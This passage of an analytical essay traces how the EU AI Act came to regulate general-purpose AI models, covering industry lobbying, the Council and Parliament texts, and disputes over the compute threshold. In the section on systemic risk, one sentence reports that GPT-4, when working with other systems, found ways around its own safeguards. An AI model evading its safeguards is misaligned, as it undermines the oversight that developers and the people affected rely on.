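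*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, finds that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Microsoft, for example, still calls itself an AI system provider, but it also offers other developers' models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft says it is working to make clear to customers which disclosures about AI-generated content are available in those models.

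### When a customer becomes a provider

In January 2025, well over a year after Kutterer had left Microsoft, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, set out the company's view of the finished law in *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*. She embraced the "concept of shared responsibility" and accepted that a supplier must support customers who build its tools into a high-risk system. As evidence of that support, she cited 33 notes Microsoft had published since 2019 on the capabilities and limits of its tools.

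Crampton said a key question was still open about when organisations that substantially fine-tune a model become providers themselves. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported that the company also wanted to know how far developers must go to prevent their customers from breaking the rules. The first bans were less than three weeks away, and Microsoft had already changed its terms to forbid customers from using its generative AI services for social scoring. It could therefore restrict a use without seeing what each customer did.

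IAPP's *Europe Data Protection Congress 2025* (2025) included a session on when a company that uses a vendor's system becomes the provider, a question the organisers described as "stressful to many businesses".

Hacker and Holweg count six ways a customer can become a provider, some of them easy to avoid. One is putting its own name on somebody else's high-risk system. The Act's branding rule mentions only high-risk systems, but Hacker and Holweg would extend it by analogy to general-purpose models. On their reading, a firm called Prompt Company should not name its rented model "PromptCompany-GPT", though "UnicornGPT" would be fine.

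The division of duties is much less clear for fine-tuning. Article 25 covers substantial changes to high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models only a recital addresses the issue, limiting a fine-tuner's duties to the changes it made. Hacker and Holweg argue that some fine-tuners must count as providers, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for certain harms. Their example is an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. The original developer was not involved and may not know about it, and producing hate speech does not by itself make a chatbot a high-risk system.

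The Commission gave a partial answer in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. As a rough guide, a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg prefer to combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they would count heavier fine-tuning and training on human feedback as substantial changes, but not light fine-tuning or giving a model access to a company's documents. In June 2026 Teichmann still considered the threshold a grey area and called for further guidance.

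Hacker and Holweg also propose that the developer test the original model in general conditions and the customer test the adapted version in the setting where it will be used. If someone keeps a copy of the original, the two firms can later run the same input through both versions to see whether a harmful output came from the original model or from the customer's changes.

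## Rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models

From the start, the AI Act was a poor fit for models that have no particular purpose until they are fine-tuned. At the POLITICO panel in May 2021, Kutterer objected that the draft required providers to define a system's intended use, even though "foundational" systems have more possible uses than anyone could list. Microsoft's account of the panel does not record what she wanted the law to do instead.

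Legislators could leave general-purpose AI out of the Act until someone gave it a specific purpose, treat all of it as high-risk because someone might put it to a high-risk use, or write separate rules for it. Each option gained supporters in the Council or the Parliament over the next two and a half years.

### The exemption of November 2021

The Slovenian presidency's compromise text of 29 November 2021 added an Article 52a that would have excluded general-purpose AI systems from the Act unless somebody used them in a high-risk application. The recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gives translation and speech recognition as examples and states that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". A company could therefore have sold one, or published it as open-source software, without taking on any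 duties under the Act.

The Slovenian text solved the problem Kutterer had raised, but it left developers with no duties for how they built their models. Leufer criticised it in December, on an Internet Governance Forum panel he shared with her. According to IGF's captions, he was open to separate rules for companies like Microsoft and Google, but thought this text let them "off the hook". He argued that it rested on the false assumption that a general-purpose system carries no risks of its own. Language models learn from text that contains racist and sexist language, he said, and they reproduce it whether or not a customer uses the model for anything on the high-risk list. He wanted the training data and design decisions assessed too.

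Kutterer did not address this in her closing remarks, though the panellists had only about three minutes left between them. Her argument and Leufer's are easier to reconcile than they seem. A developer can test whether a model produces racist text without knowing how every customer will use it, but it is much harder to test whether the model ranks nurses' CVs fairly before anyone has decided to use it for that.

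### Back into the Council's text

France reversed the exemption when it took over the presidency. Its text of 13 May 2022 deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, which gave some of the high-risk duties to providers of general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Almost any language model may be used to sort CVs, so a rule about possible uses covers far more developers than a rule about intended ones.

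Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain minutes of the Council's discussions. Some governments welcomed the French proposal, while others insisted that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI at all. The Commission had at first seen no need even to define the term, because the Act regulated only high-risk uses, but now supported including it.

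The Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the text but postponed deciding how the duties would apply to it. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the position adopted in December 2022 left the Commission to adapt the duties to general-purpose systems later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules adopted under an existing law. In her January 2024 analysis, Kutterer explained that this avoided a clash between governments whose views were moving further apart. She also pointed out that a provider could escape regulation by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. Such a clause would be easy for a developer to add and would not address Leufer's concern about training data.

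### Which small firms?

On 27 September 2022, ten trade associations led by BSA urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. The Czech presidency planned to present its latest changes to a working group of national officials two days later, and a Council of the EU (2022) document lists the article on general-purpose AI among the main changes.

According to BSA's (2022) press release, the associations argued that including general-purpose AI in the Act would abandon the principle of matching duties to risk, burden low-risk AI with "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations", harm open-source development, and slow the adoption of AI in Europe. The first objection matters most for the structure of the law. The associations reasoned that a model most customers use to translate menus should not carry the duties of a recruitment system just because one customer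 might use it to rank job applicants.

Microsoft belonged to BSA at the time. BSA named it as a member in comments on a US draft framework from March 2022 and again in a November filing to India's telecoms regulator (BSA, 2022). According to Schyns, Microsoft created the association in 1988. But IBM, Oracle, SAP and dozens of other companies were also members, and the statement gives the ten associations' position, not Microsoft's.

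An open letter that Microsoft sent to the Czech presidency that autumn is better evidence of the company's own position. In the passages that Schyns quotes, Microsoft saw "no need" for separate rules on general-purpose AI and argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. Kutterer had made a similar argument in 2021, but she is not on record as concluding from it that separate rules were unnecessary. Schyns attributes the letter to the company and does not mention her.

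Both sides cited the interests of small firms. BSA warned that small developers would face requirements they could not meet. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, saw a greater danger in exempting large developers. Most small firms cannot afford to train a cutting-edge model, so they rent one through an API. If the duties fell on them, they would have to vouch for work they did not do and cannot inspect. The alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* argues that these customers have no access to the source data (Article 10), cannot write the full technical documentation (Article 11), and cannot guarantee that the developer managed risks and quality properly (Articles 9 and 17). The alliance asked for providers of large models to carry "a fair share of the burden" before selling them.

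Both warnings can be right because they concern different small firms. An exemption would help start-ups that train their own general-purpose models but hurt those that rent models from other companies. The alliance expected the second group to be much larger, with a handful of developers supplying potentially hundreds of firms.

Sebastiano Toffaletti, its secretary general, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in the network to sign BSA's letter, and that the alliance had advised those firms against it. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors include Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, but the organisation says that they have no voting rights and that it forms its positions with its member associations. It also pointed out that the proposed duties would apply to many European start-ups.

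### Meetings and results

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its February 2023 report is openly partisan, but it is also one of the few attempts to count the lobbying. On 16 January 2023, the project Parltrack collected 35,287 records of lobby meetings from the Parliament's website. Schyns selected those whose title or related field mentioned AI or the Parliament's AI committee, and sorted the lobbyists by type. Of the 1,012 meetings selected, 565 (56%) were with business interests, made up of 391 with companies and 174 with trade associations. About a quarter were with academics, think tanks and civil society.

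Google had the most meetings, 28. BEUC, Kutterer's former employer, had 18 and Microsoft 14.

The total became known as at least 565 meetings "on the AI Act", a phrase that PYMNTS reprinted. That phrase is too specific, because the count also included meetings about AI in general. But the records also leave out many meetings. Only the members leading the work on a law had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Schyns contacted them. Assistants did not have to report any, although one told her that sensible lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because they do the drafting. The Council had no comparable records.

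Schyns also found that Microsoft asked the Commission for a meeting days after the proposal came out, to discuss "the right balance on the regulatory front" and Europe's position between the United States and China. In July 2021 Microsoft's lobbyists discussed the proposal, including its effect on start-ups, with Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department in charge of it.

Members of the centrist Renew group and the centre-right European People's Party held 61% of the meetings with industry, and their amendments gave the original developers of general-purpose systems only limited duties. The Greens and the Left, who met industry far less, wanted to class any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. Lobbying may have produced this pattern, but lobbyists also tend to visit politicians who already agree with them, so the evidence doesn't show what the meetings changed.

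Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* concludes that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results", because both the Council and the Parliament had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. The delay suited the companies, but the associations had asked for general-purpose AI to be excluded from the Act, and the Council had kept it in. Kutterer's explanation, that the governments could not agree, accounts for the delay at least as well. Schyns, who wrote the report, concedes that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked. Four months after the report, the Parliament backed much stricter rules than the associations had wanted.

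### The Parliament's text and Microsoft's licence

The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 placed duties on developers of foundation models regardless of how the models were used. As Kutterer describes it, developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's safety and rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models also had to disclose that AI had produced the output, design their models not to generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had used.

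Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded two weeks later in a chapter published on 29 June, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023). He supported obligations only for "a defined class of highly capable foundation models", in proportion to each model's risk. He also wanted obligations for operators of the data centres used to develop and run these models. He argued that AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, should have "safety brakes" and run only in licensed data centres.

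Smith proposed licensing for the models too. He suggested it for a voluntary G7 code that the signatory countries would then write into their own laws, not as an amendment to the AI Act.

This was a change from Microsoft's letter of the previous autumn, in which the company had seen no need for a section on general-purpose AI. A duty calibrated to "model-level risk" assumes that a model can be risky before anybody gives it a purpose, as Leufer had argued in 2021. Smith also described the value chain differently. Microsoft had placed accountability with those closest to the people affected in 2021, but Smith placed it with those closest to the decisions on "design, deployment, and use", which include the developer's design decisions. He also said that Microsoft fully supported requiring developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, a duty the company had earlier wanted to move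 towards customers.

Smith's licensing proposal was a limited change because it placed no duties on the makers of ordinary general-purpose models, whereas the Parliament had just voted for duties on all foundation models. He also proposed that cloud companies should know their customers, as banks must, but a supplier can know that its customer is a restaurant without knowing whether the restaurant is sending it reviews or CVs. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, could also afford a licence more easily than a newcomer could. Kutterer was still at Microsoft in June 2023, but the proposals carry Smith's name, and no evidence connects her with their drafting.

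### The last weeks of the trilogue

Unlike Smith, about fifteen trade associations, including BSA, asked the negotiators in late September 2023 to concentrate on high-risk uses and not impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

Six associations, again including BSA, repeated the objection on 27 November in a statement published by DOT Europe (2023). By then the negotiators were discussing special duties for "highly capable" or "high impact" models. The associations complained that the criteria for these models had no clear link to the risk of the systems people would build with the models. They also opposed new copyright duties, which no impact assessment had examined and which they considered out of place in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights.

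Smith had asked for a class of highly capable models, but an association that Microsoft had belonged to a year earlier was attacking the criteria for one. The positions are partly compatible, since a company can want such a class and dislike how legislators define it. But the associations still measured risk by the finished system, whereas Smith had accepted that the model has a risk level too. The associations came close to the DIGITAL SME Alliance on one point, wanting the Act to set up a formal way for model developers to pass on information about capabilities and limitations.

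Several member states challenged the Parliament's approach that autumn, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Days before the final round, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish presidency's compromise on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours.

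### What developers of models have to do

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The duties depend on the kind of model.

| Model | Duties of its provider |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, including on training and testing; give firms that build on the model the information they need; have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
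| Open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the public summary |
| Model with systemic risk, open-source or not | All the duties in the first row; also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack |

A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A developer can estimate this figure by multiplying its computers' speed by the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would together perform 4 × 10^18 a second and pass the threshold after about 29 days.

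A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can also change the threshold.

To decide which models count as general-purpose, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a lower figure of 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. According to Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, the Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" and gives examples of models that exceed the figure but should not count, for instance because they can produce only a narrow range of output.

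### Risk-based, but with a threshold that ages

The associations had warned in 2022 that rules for general-purpose AI would overturn the risk-based approach. Kutterer, by then a researcher in Grenoble, disagreed in her January 2024 analysis, finding "no substantial deviation" from it. Systemic risks are by nature not tied to one use, so covering them adds a category of risk while still matching duties to risk. In her view, the documentation duties developed the cooperation between suppliers and providers that the 2021 proposal had already encouraged. These duties burden a few companies and help everyone who builds on their models.

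This does not show that Kutterer retracted the position she held as a lobbyist. BSA had objected to a different text, which extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, and there is no record that Kutterer endorsed BSA's statement. But the argument she made in 2021 is weaker against the final rules, because a developer can document how it trained a model without listing every use.

She was more critical of the threshold. The negotiators had considered figures between 10^21 and 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. Smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, so developers would need less and less computing power for the same capabilities. The threshold would therefore "decay over time".

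The definition of systemic risk seemed circular to Kutterer because the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. She tested the definition against OpenAI's published list of risks for GPT-4, which ranged from false answers and bias to help with weapons. Most had already appeared in smaller models. The clearest new risk arose when GPT-4 worked with other systems and found ways around its own safeguards. Read literally, the definition might exclude an old risk such as disinformation even after it had become systemic. Kutterer expected developers to use this uncertainty to challenge their designation.

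She also asked why developers of narrow models did not have the same documentation duties, since a firm that buys a biased image classifier needs information about it just as much.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought the agreement was too weak. Two days after the deal, he called the minimum duties "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). He wanted every developer of a foundation model to test it for dangerous behaviour and protect it against attack. He also considered the threshold too high from the outset, because to his knowledge only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

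Hacker argued that it is more economical for developers to correct a fault in a model once than for their customers to correct it a thousand times. This is the cheapest-cost-avoider principle that Engler and Renda had applied to the value chain. He cited an estimate by the non-profit The Future Society that compliance would add about 1% to the development costs of a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs. The argument is strong for faults that every customer inherits, such as poor security, and weaker for harms that depend on the setting. A lower threshold would also become outdated in the way Kutterer described.

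Meyers and colleagues wrote their November 2025 paper for CERRE, whose members include companies and regulators. Microsoft and Amazon were among those that gave the project support or input, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Meyers and colleagues explain that legislators did not leave responsibility solely with the firms that build finished systems because they did not want those firms and the model developers blaming each other. The firms said they could not answer for risks in the model, while the developers said they could not answer for risks that appear only in a finished system.

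The authors still object to the threshold. They argue that counting training operations is inconsistent with the rest of the Act, which mostly describes what AI does without favouring a particular technology. Training compute may also become a poor guide to risk, because developers can now transfer a large model's abilities to a small one through distillation. The authors recommend that the AI Office reconsider the threshold. BSA (2025) had made a similar complaint in May about the draft guidelines, calling the measure rigid and noting that the AI Office expected to update it.

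Microsoft's support for the project is a reason to read the paper carefully, but Kutterer had independently reached much the same conclusion about the threshold, and the Commission accepts that the measure is imperfect. Not all of the paper's findings favour model developers. Meyers and colleagues point out that the provider of a model without systemic risk has no duty to monitor it after release, and that the Act does not require the provider and its customers to tell each other about serious incidents. If a health chatbot built on such a model gave dangerous advice, other firms using the same model might never hear of it.
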